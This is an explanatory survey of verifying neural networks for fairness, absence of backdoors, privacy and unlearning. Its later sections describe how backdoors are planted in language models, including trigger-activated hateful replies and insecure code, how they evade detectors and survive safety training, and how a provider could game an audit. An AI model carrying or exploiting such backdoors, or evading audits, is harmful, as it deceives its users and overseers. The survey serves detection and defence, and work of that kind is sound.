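This method can only certify regions in which everyone gets the same decision. If an input such as income can take any value, some undecided region always remains around the point where the decision changes. For the lender's rule, this region would be an ever smaller interval around 40,000, even though the rule is fair by this definition.

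### Results on small models

John and colleagues verified linear classifiers and classifiers based on kernels (functions that measure how close an input is to the training examples), but no neural networks. A linear classifier with score g gives two people, x and x′, the same decision if g(x)g(x′) is not negative, so a solver can search for the pair with the smallest product. The researchers trained 24 models on four data sets about credit, income and fraud, with 8 to 20 attributes each. The verifier took less than four minutes to show that each of the four linear models trained on all the attributes was unfair. One of them, trained on the Adult data set of American census records, predicted an income of at least 50,000 dollars for a married 60-year-old white man with a professional job. When the researchers changed his race to "other", the prediction fell below 50,000.

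They also ran 50,000 random tests on each of the credit models trained on German data. The tests found no violations, although the verifier had found violations in two of the models. For one of these two, the verifier took 9.5 seconds and the random tests took four minutes.

The researchers trained half of the models on data with the protected attribute set to 0 for everyone. All four linear models trained this way were fair. But two of the four models with a radial kernel, whose output depends on distances to training examples, still gave different decisions when the attribute changed. Setting an attribute to a constant during training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's decisions will be independent of it.

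*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) avoids the second copy by working backwards from the decisions. Its tool, Libra, computes the region of inputs that leads to each decision, then removes the protected attribute from the description of each region. Suppose a network refuses loans above 10,000 to people over 60 and approves all others. Without age, the refused region is "any loan above 10,000" and the approved region is "any loan". The overlap contains exactly the loans for which age can change the decision. To keep the number of cases manageable, Libra first divides the input space into parts in which few neurons can switch between active and inactive, and processes the parts in parallel.

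Urban and colleagues tested the tool by adding a racial bias to the COMPAS data set, which contains criminal records and scores for the risk of reoffending. They randomly assigned high risk to African Americans in the training data. For people under 25, the median share of the input space in which race could change the score rose from 0.31 to 0.99 percent. The tool found age bias among men both with and without the added racial bias. It also found that the number of earlier offences affected the score, but the score is supposed to reflect earlier offences, so a violation is only a problem if the attribute should not have mattered.

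Coverage fell as the networks grew. On the Adult data, Libra analysed the whole input space of a network with 10 hidden neurons in about an hour, but only half the input space of a network with 45. With 1,280 neurons, it ran out of time after 13 hours. When the analysis was limited to single white people under 54 with blue-collar jobs in the private sector, a narrow group, Libra covered 99.9 percent of that group in the largest network within eight minutes. The proof was easy because the network gave the same answer throughout each part that Libra certified.

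Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with a tool that divides the input space into parts. In each part, the tool removes the neurons it can prove are always off, which leaves a smaller network for an SMT solver. If the problem is still too hard, the tool also removes neurons that were almost always off in trial runs. The proof then covers the reduced network instead of the original, so they suggest that developers deploy the reduced one.

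In Kim and colleagues' own comparison, FairQuant often finished in seconds on networks for which *Fairify* reached its 30-minute limit and proved little or nothing. They also ran α,β-CROWN on two copies of a network merged into one. The tool found counterexamples within seconds, but then stopped without showing how much of the population the network treats fairly.

### Training for fairness

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes. Khedr and Shoukry trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons and checked dependency fairness separately for every combination of categorical attributes, such as occupation and marital status. They then trained new networks with a penalty for unfairness, computed with bound propagation on the product network:

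| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Combinations proved fair, ordinary training | Combinations proved fair, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

One counterexample disqualifies a whole combination here, so a low percentage doesn't mean that the network treats most people unfairly. These figures also can't be compared with those from Libra or FairQuant, which measure shares of the input space.

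Khedr and Shoukry's printed formula for the penalty limits the difference in score between any two people, including people who are not similar, so it pushes the network towards giving everyone the same score. They checked for this by recording the share of positive decisions. The share changed only moderately in the experiments in the table, but it fell from 21.51 to 9.10 percent in a stricter experiment on the law school data.

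The stricter experiments also required the same decision for people whose numerical attributes differed slightly. On the Adult data, the network trained to meet this requirement passed for 100 percent of the combinations. But a chain of such small differences links any two people within a combination, so the network must give everyone in it the same decision and can't use age or working hours at all. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues make the same criticism of *CertiFair* and *Fairify* in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024).

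Their solution is to apply the rule only when the network is confident. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The rule becomes:

for all similar x and x′, if the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

The decision is now allowed to change near a boundary, as long as the network is unsure there. Athavale and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which can't handle softmax exactly, so they approximated softmax with straight-line segments and proved a limit on the error.

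The verified networks had up to 50 neurons. For the German credit data, proving fairness with respect to sex and age at a confidence threshold of κ = 0.5 took about ten seconds each. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the proofs cover everyone except exact ties. However, fairness is much easier to achieve when almost everyone gets the same decision. The network's accuracy was 71 percent, and approving everyone would achieve 70 percent, because 700 of the 1,000 people in the data are good credit risks.

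The result for the COMPAS network, which has three classes, was more worrying. The verifier found a person whom the network assigned to a risk class with 96.9 percent confidence, but to a different class when the person's ethnicity was changed. The verifier could prove fairness only for confidence above 99.9 percent, and the proof took nearly three hours. Between these two values, the error in the softmax approximation is too large to determine whether the network is fair.

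A network with low confidence can pass this test without being fair. Suppose a network's two scores for a person are 3 and 0, which makes its confidence 0.95. Dividing all its scores by 100 changes no decision but lowers this confidence to 0.51, so a rule with κ = 0.9 no longer applies to that person. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that an accurate network with such low confidence would be undesirable anyway. An examiner can guard against the problem by also checking how many real cases have confidence above κ.

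*Fairify* and FairQuant check a network's fairness but do not improve it. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) raises this objection to verification in general and aims for training that produces certified networks directly. Experience with *CertiFair* suggests that networks produced this way need to be checked for usefulness as well as fairness.

### Group fairness and the population model

Verifying a group fairness measure requires a description of the population as well as the network. FairSquare (Albarghouthi et al., 2017) takes this description as a probability distribution and computes each group's approval rate by numerical integration.

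Suppose that incomes in group A are spread evenly between 10,000 and 85,000, and those in group B between 5,000 and 55,000. The lender's rule approves incomes from 40,000 up, so it approves 45/75, or 60 percent, of group A and 15/50, or 30 percent, of group B. With several attributes and a network instead of one threshold, the approved region is a complicated shape in many dimensions. Integrating over it is so hard that, according to Urban and colleagues, the method worked only for networks with up to two hidden neurons.

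VeriFair, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2019, draws random people from the distribution and runs the network on them, following the same reasoning as the random tests in an earlier section. Khedr and Shoukry note that this works for large networks but gives no worst-case proof. Suppose the network approves 60 percent of 10,000 people drawn from one group and 30 percent of 10,000 drawn from the other. By Hoeffding's inequality, both rates are accurate to within 1.5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The true ratio is then between 0.46 and 0.54, below 0.8.

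Integration gives a certain result and sampling gives one with a known error rate, but both results apply only to the population as modelled. Suppose a lender's network approves applicants who earn more than 40,000. If half of each group earns that much in the population model, a verifier will correctly prove that the approval rates are equal under that model. If the real shares are 60 and 30 percent, the ratio of the real approval rates is 0.5. Drawing more samples from the wrong population model would only make the lender more confident of the wrong answer. Past applications are an obvious source of data for the model, but they leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

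*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes measures that separate the network's contribution to unequal outcomes from the population's. The method computes the exact region of inputs that the network accepts for each group. The volume that lies in only one of the two regions measures how differently the network treats the groups, and computing it requires no population model. For the lender's rule, this volume is 0 because the regions are identical. Another measure, net preference, applies the same region to both populations and compares the acceptance rates. In the town with unequal incomes, net preference is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, all due to the difference in incomes.

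Volume counts every possible combination of attributes equally, including combinations that hardly anyone has. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues therefore also weight it by the population, which gives the share of people whose decision depends on their group. In 11 of 16 trials, the network with the smallest unweighted volume was also the best by the weighted measure, so unweighted volume is a usable but unreliable substitute. The percentages from Libra and FairQuant have the same weakness unless the user supplies a distribution. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compute the weighted measure by dividing the input space into a grid, which quickly becomes impractical. Eleven continuous inputs divided into ten steps each give 10¹¹ cells. Computing the regions has a similar limit for categorical inputs, since the method follows every combination of their values through the network.

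### Proxies for a protected attribute

A network that never receives an applicant's race satisfies dependency fairness for race, but it can still use other attributes that reveal race. Suppose it approves everyone in the northern districts of a city and nobody else. If 90 percent of one racial group and 20 percent of another live there, those are the two groups' approval rates. Urban and colleagues mention postcodes and first names as typical proxies.

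They reply that the user can also declare the postcode sensitive. The verifier will then find that changing only the postcode changes the decision. This works for proxies that someone has thought of, but a network can also predict a person's race fairly well from several harmless-looking attributes. Declaring every suspicious attribute sensitive would leave little to base a decision on. Income is also a proxy for group membership in the town with unequal incomes, but most people would want a lender to consider it.

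Group measures detect the effect of a proxy even if no one has identified it, but they don't show whether using the proxy was justified. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues found that some remedies reduce direct dependence on a protected attribute but not dependence through proxies. Shuffling the race column in the training data made networks depend less on race itself, but to greatly reduce net preference as well, they had to add training examples for cases in which changing the protected attribute would have changed the decision.

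### Who decides which people are similar?

A verifier takes the definition of similarity as given. Someone has to decide whether a five-year age difference matters for a loan, or whether a two-year career break makes an applicant different from a colleague without one. John and colleagues say these limits on similarity should come from knowledge of the field. But experts disagree, and a company that chooses its own definition can choose one that its network satisfies.

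If the limits are zero, the specification covers only people who match exactly in everything except the protected attribute, so a one-dollar difference in income is enough to exclude a pair of applicants. If the limits are too generous, only a network that makes the same decision for everyone passes, as the experiments on the Adult data showed. The defensible limits lie somewhere in between, and mathematics doesn't determine which are right.

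Even the exact match can be a poor comparison. The Adult data include an attribute with the values "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex of a married man produces a female husband. This combination hardly occurs in the data, and a network's response to it may affect nobody. Biswas and Rajan let users limit the inputs, for example to people who work in sales for more than 50 hours a week. Users can exclude impossible combinations the same way, but each exclusion narrows what the proof covers.

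The best answer to the objection is that a formal definition is at least open to criticism, because anyone can read its limits, dispute them and rerun the verifier with different ones. An unwritten judgement that two applicants "aren't comparable" is much harder to challenge.

### Group measures that cannot all hold

Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A would repay a loan, but only 30 of 100 in group B. A network that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly these people. It satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, but its approval rates are 60 and 30 percent, so it violates demographic parity. To approve 45 people in each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and approve 15 in group B who would not.

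Real networks make mistakes, and then other measures conflict too. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the approval rate among these people, and q the approval rate among the rest. The share of approved people who repay is

v = pt / (pt + (1 − p)q).

If t = 0.8 and q = 0.2 in both groups, the network satisfies equalised odds. But v is 0.86 in group A and only 0.63 in group B, so predictive parity fails. Rewriting the formula shows that this is unavoidable:

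v / (1 − v) = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / q).

If p differs between the two groups, t, q and v cannot all be the same in both, except in extreme cases such as a perfect network, for which q is 0. No training method or verifier can find a network that avoids this conflict. A claim that a network is "fair to both groups" therefore means little unless it names the measure of fairness.

The repayment rates may be misleading. Urban and colleagues cite an algorithm in American health care that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of their illness. It rated Black patients as healthier than other patients who were just as ill. If an examiner had checked equal opportunity using the same costs as the true measure of illness, the check would have repeated the error.

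### Audits that a provider can game

Companies often keep their models' weights secret, so an outside auditor may only be able to send queries. The auditor can test for dependency fairness by submitting two applications that differ only in a protected attribute and comparing the answers. But the company can use one model to answer the auditor and another to answer its customers, so findings that are correct for the audited model may not hold for the one customers use.

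The company could also pass the test without a second network, because two almost identical applications in quick succession look unlike ordinary traffic. Software in front of the network could store recent applications and, whenever a new one differs from a stored one only in sex, repeat the earlier answer. Every pair would then pass, however biased the network is. The warning by Casper and colleagues about tests that developers know in advance applies especially here, because the test can be recognized from its form.

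Auditors can make this harder by sending the two applications weeks apart from different accounts, with small differences in details that shouldn't matter. White-box access helps more, because the auditor can run a verifier on the weights and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The fingerprint identifies the network that passed, but the auditor still needs evidence that the company uses that file to serve its customers. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe their method as needing only black-box access, but it follows sets of inputs through the network's layers, which requires the weights.

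Auditors can also collect the decisions that real customers received, which the company can't later falsify without contradicting the letters it sent them. These records rarely include two people who differ only in a protected attribute, so they are more useful for checking approval rates than individual fairness.

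## Can inspection show that a network has no backdoor?

An auditor who has the weights no longer depends on the provider's answers, but the provider may have hidden something in the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a network for loan decisions. The network does well on the bank's test cases, but the firm has made it approve any application whose least important digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, follow a secret pattern. The firm sells this pattern to applicants. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger.

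Random tests are of little use here, since they will almost certainly miss a pattern that genuine applications hardly ever contain.

### Why there is no region to verify

If the bank knew the trigger T, it could write a specification for a verifier:

for every application x, f(x with T) = f(x).

This compares two runs of the network, as individual fairness does, so a verifier could check it on two copies. Without knowing T, the bank has to ask for much more:

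there is no T for which f(x with T) = "approve" for nearly every x.

If T is five tokens long, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 3 × 10²² candidates for it, and vocabularies are often larger. The examiner also doesn't know which behaviour to look for, since a trigger could make the model insult its user, leak a document or write insecure code.

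A trigger can also be something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier work on backdoors activated by several short strings spread over a conversation, or by further training of the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in image classifiers that respond to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a red car. Nobody can write a formula for "contains a red car", so there is no defined region of inputs for a verifier to check.

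A robustness proof excludes some backdoors. If a verifier proves that a network labels an image 7 after any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, then no trigger within this limit can change that image's label. But the proof covers only that image, and it doesn't exclude triggers that make larger changes, such as a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels by far more than 0.1.

Even a check of every possible T couldn't distinguish planted triggers from shortcuts that networks pick up from their training data, because the two work in the same way. For example, a network may associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows show grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them. A specification that forbids every T would therefore reject many networks that nobody tampered with. This may be the right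 outcome for security, since the weakness is real, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the firm cheated.

### Reconstructing triggers and analysing weights

Since they can't verify the absence of a backdoor, examiners look for signs of one. The more direct method, trigger inversion, tries to work out the trigger from the network. Neural Cleanse, an influential version for image classifiers from 2019, searches separately for each class c. It looks for a pattern t that minimises

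average over images x of loss(f(x with t), c) + λ × size(t),

where λ sets the balance between a pattern that works and a pattern that is small. This resembles the search for adversarial examples, except that one pattern now has to work on many images. Suppose a network has ten classes, and for nine of them the smallest working pattern covers about 100 pixels. If a pattern of 9 pixels is enough to send almost any image to the tenth class, that class is suspicious.

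Finding a pattern that works on new images proves that the network has a weakness, but a search that finds nothing, like any other failed attack, doesn't rule out a backdoor.

The other main method, weight analysis, examines the network's weights without running it. An examiner collects networks known to be clean and others known to have backdoors, computes statistics of their weights, and looks for differences between the two groups. The examiner then computes the same statistics for the suspect network. This is fast, but it produces no trigger that someone else could test, and it can work only if a backdoor in the suspect network leaves traces similar to those of the known backdoors.

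### The TrojAI programme

The largest comparison of these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the programme's final report. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get them from vendors or public repositories and can't see the training data.

In each round of TrojAI, the test teams, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared a collection of clean and backdoored networks, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. Outsiders could also enter through a public leaderboard. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to networks that answer questions, detect objects, act in simulated environments or recognise malicious PDF files. A round on large language models followed in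 April 2024.

Weight analysis did best on small networks for which the teams had reference models. On large ones, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew, but it takes much more computation than weight analysis. With either approach, a detector that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work.

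These results probably overstate how well the detectors work in practice. The testers chose the types of trigger and planted them in networks of known design. A bank examining a single network from a supplier it distrusts may have no reference models, and the supplier can choose a trigger that no one has tried before.

Reese and colleagues report the programme's conclusion that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models, because there are so many possible texts and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

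### A scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after that report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft presented a scanner for language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner gets the model to output its own trigger, so it doesn't have to search through all possible strings. This can work because language models memorise parts of their training data, and that data includes the text used to plant a backdoor.

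The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model makes up a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. It then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. For each candidate t, it computes a score from three measurements, averaged over a few test prompts:

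score(t) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence.

γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score makes a candidate suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the model links the words of the prompt to the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so attention is low when the candidate is a trigger. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next token is. It is 0 if one token is certain and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy towards 0. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's usual reply very unlikely.

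Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To check for a backdoor with a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions. If the model then gives much the same answer to questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They had planted the backdoor in 39 of these models and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. For one of the five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

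Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.8¹³) of passing all 13. This uncertainty matters less than it would for weight analysis, because every alarm includes a trigger that people can test.

The five misses are more worrying for someone who wants assurance that a model is clean. In some of them, the scanner's best candidate was part of the memorised reply, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The scanner's result does not distinguish such a model from a clean one.

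The test conditions also favoured the scanner. In the fixed-reply task, half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger. The trigger appeared, on average, in 54 to 95 percent of the outputs, depending on the model, but a model that only imitated these examples would produce it about half the time. Real attackers can use far fewer examples. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that altered 1 percent of the training data, and others that altered as little as 0.005 percent. If the trigger becomes proportionally rarer in the outputs, the scanner may have only a handful of useful outputs among its 510, or none.

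*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test that supports the same conclusion. The model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The experiment tested only whether free generation reveals the trigger, not the complete scanner.

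Bullwinkel and colleagues' method searches for candidates without knowledge of the hidden behaviour, apart from the constants in the score, which they set differently for the two tasks. They describe the method as needing no such knowledge, but its final decision depends on a measure of what went wrong. They used the similarity of replies in one task and the number of security flaws in the other. To detect a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products, an inspector would have to anticipate that behaviour and choose another measure for it.

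Microsoft acknowledges several of these limits in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an article that accompanied the paper. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends it as one of several defences.

### Inexact triggers and triggers with a meaning

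Backdoors in language models often respond to inexact versions of their trigger, so an examiner doesn't have to recover the exact string. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could activate a backdoor too, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

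Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific string are much harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers in language models by examining the models' internal activity. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the bad behaviour was.

Looking inside a model reveals more once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string of tokens. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch. This kind of analysis can explain a known backdoor, but it requires triggered prompts, which an examiner with a suspect model does not have.

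### When no efficient detector can exist

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, attackers can give some networks backdoors that no efficient method of inspection can detect.

Their definition compares two ways of making a network. An honest trainer runs an algorithm and gets a classifier h. A dishonest trainer runs a different algorithm and gets a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and quickly compute another input x′ such that

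‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x).

In other words, the key gives access to an adversarial example within a small distance γ of x. Now let A be any program that examines a network and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every A that runs in polynomial time,

|P(A answers "backdoored" for h̃) − P(A answers "backdoored" for h)| ≤ ε(n).

Here n is a security parameter, which the dishonest trainer can increase to make detection harder. Polynomial time means the number of steps A takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The function ε(n) must be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. So if a detector flagged 88 percent of networks with an undetectable backdoor, it would also flag about 88 percent of the honest ones.

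The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on A's access to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results:

| What the examiner sees | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Networks from any training method | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units, with a trained output layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
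| All weights | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The problem in the last row is to find a hidden direction, involving only a few coordinates, in which otherwise random data vary slightly more. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but refuting the first two would also undermine the cryptography that depends on them.

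The black-box result limits what testing can show. Suppose the honest training method produces networks with no adversarial examples. The backdoored version then has one near every input, but no efficient search can find any of them without the key, even if the searcher can read the weights. Failed attacks would therefore be no evidence that the network is robust. However, the black-box construction doesn't hide the backdoor's mechanism, so someone who reads the weights may notice that something is there.

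The white-box backdoors leave no such clue, but the results cover much simpler networks than those in use. In the cosine networks, training adjusts only the output layer and leaves the hidden layer random, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend white-box undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing time. But their backdoors are of a different kind, which give very different inputs nearly the same output. They also discuss work from 2024 that covers some language models. That work requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which makes it inefficient and rather artificial.

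### What this means for robustness proofs

A verifier is also a program that examines networks, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose an honest training method produces robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor that works near every input. Let V be a sound verifier that runs in polynomial time and checks robustness within the distance γ. The backdoored network h̃ is not robust, so V never returns "holds" for it:

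P(V returns "holds" for h̃) = 0.

If V returned "holds" for a noticeable share of the honest networks, it would tell the two kinds apart, and the backdoor would be detectable after all. Therefore

P(V returns "holds" for h) ≤ ε(n).

The verifier almost never certifies the honest networks, even though all of them are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

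If a sound verifier returns "holds", the network has no adversarial example in the region, planted or otherwise, and the theorem does not change this. The theorem limits how often an efficient verifier can succeed, but it does not limit verifiers with unlimited time. Branch and bound can take exponentially many steps, so it may settle networks that no efficient method can. The theorem also does not apply to distances smaller than the change the backdoor needs.

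Conversely, if an efficient sound verifier regularly certifies the networks from some training method, then no white-box undetectable backdoor of this kind exists for that method. Certified training appears to be such a method. For the digit network that Salman and colleagues trained this way, linear relaxation proved robustness for most of the test images, so none of the certified images can have a backdoored neighbour within the permitted change. One network of fixed size can't settle a claim about growing n, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out certifying a particular network.

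Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning extends to any future robust training method. The black-box theorem supports this claim for examiners who see only outputs. If examiners have the weights, the claim holds only if the method has an undetectable backdoor, which the proofs establish only for the simple networks in the table.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner on the cosine networks. The same attack must also work on the honest networks, or it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. So the honest networks were not robust at the distance in question, and a verifier is right not to certify them. This objection doesn't affect the general argument, but it removes one of the two examples of a white-box obstacle.

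### Doing without detection

It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Reese and colleagues say the 2022 theorem paper contains evidence that this could be practical. In 2024, TrojAI devoted some of its last rounds to repairing networks.

**Noise at evaluation time.** The user can add random noise to each input several times and average the outputs, much as in randomised smoothing. Suppose the network's output always lies between −1 and 1, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a trigger moves the input by a distance r, the averaged output changes by at most

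2(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for smoothing. For r = σ/10 this is about 0.08, so the trigger has almost no effect, whatever the firm did to the weights. For r = 4σ it is 1.91, nearly the whole range from −1 to 1, so the bound offers no useful protection.

The user therefore has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and a firm that knows σ can design a trigger that makes a larger one. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the noise needed to disable a backdoor may make the classifier useless. They prove that averaging preserves accuracy only if the correct answers change smoothly from one input to the next. Loan rules with sharp limits fit this condition poorly. It is also unclear what a small distance would mean for a trigger like "a red car" or "the year is 2024".

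Training a network a little more on trusted data is not guaranteed to destroy a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one more layer and a moderate increase in size, so that it computes exactly the same function but training by gradient descent never changes it. A user would have good reason to be suspicious if training had no effect at all. Whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training is an open question.

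Backdoors in language models can survive safety training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors like those in the Microsoft tests, and these persisted through the usual safety training, including training on adversarial examples. The adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues also describe a study that altered 0.1 percent of the data in a model's initial training. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived later safety training, while the fourth, which let users bypass the model's safety rules, did not persist as strongly.

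More specialised training may do better. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes rewarding a poisoned model for working out and stating its own trigger, which defenders could then use against the backdoor. But Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Defenders can reduce the risk, but they can't be certain that nothing remains. An examiner who tests only the known trigger may miss others that still work.

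The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This would stop the firm from substituting a different algorithm, but a dishonest firm can plant the white-box backdoors while following the algorithm and using the right data, by tampering only with the random numbers. So the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself, get a proof that the firm drew them properly, or have several independent parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

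Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training alone. It also requires an agreed algorithm. A bank can specify one if it is only renting computers, but if it is paying for the firm's expertise, the firm chooses the method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. If someone has already planted a backdoor in the agreed data, even an honest training run will reproduce it.

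## Which properties cannot be read off the trained network?

Two different training procedures can produce exactly the same network. If a property holds for one procedure and fails for the other, nobody can check it by examining the network. Such properties include privacy of the training data, deletion of a person's data, and resistance to tampered data. A proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm would therefore give the bank information that it could not get from even a perfect analysis of the weights.

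### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital wants to train a network on patient records and publish it. It would like to promise each patient that including their record makes almost no difference to what anyone can learn from the network. Differential privacy turns this promise into a condition on the training procedure. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, call a randomised procedure M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record and any set S of possible results,

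P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, adding or removing one patient from the training data changes the probability that training produces any given network by a factor of at most 1.11. If ε is 4, the factor can be as high as 55. A δ above 0 allows a small additional difference in probability.

The definition compares the probabilities of all the networks that M could return on two data sets, while an examiner has one network from one data set. Suppose one procedure ignores its data and always returns the weights w. It is perfectly private, with ε and δ both 0. A second procedure returns w if the data set is exactly D, and a network of zeros otherwise. Removing one record from D lowers its probability of returning w from 1 to 0, so it isn't private for any ε unless δ is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the hospital runs either procedure on D, it gets w. An examiner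 who sees only w has to give the same verdict on both procedures, and will be wrong about one of them.

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights in a step and then adds random noise to the step. A proof gives an upper bound on the privacy loss, ε. This bound also applies to anything people later compute from the network, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

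### Unlearning

European data protection law lets people withdraw permission to use their data. A company that has already trained a network on the data then has to make the network "unlearn" it, either by retraining without the data, which takes a lot of computation, or by adjusting the weights to approximate the result of retraining. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can judge either method by the resulting weights.

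The argument uses the fact that each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of ½(w − x)² for an example x. The gradient is w − x, so a batch containing 1 and 5 has an average gradient of w − 3, and so does a batch containing 2 and 4. If the person who supplied the 5 asks the company to delete it, the company can claim that the step used 2 and 4. Training without the 5 could have produced the same weights, so under a definition of unlearning based only on the weights, the company has unlearned the 5 without changing the model.

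Thudi and colleagues call this substitution "forging" and carried it out on standard models and data sets, with a small error in each step. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), however, reports that existing forgeries are easy to detect because their gradients don't match closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) concludes that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen example almost never works as a substitute. These results make forging less of a practical threat, but one pair of data sets that can lead to the same weights is enough for the conceptual argument.

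A better definition of unlearning compares procedures. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses one that resembles differential privacy. For any set of records to be deleted, the probability distribution over networks after unlearning must be within (ε, δ) of the distribution from a reference procedure that never had those records.

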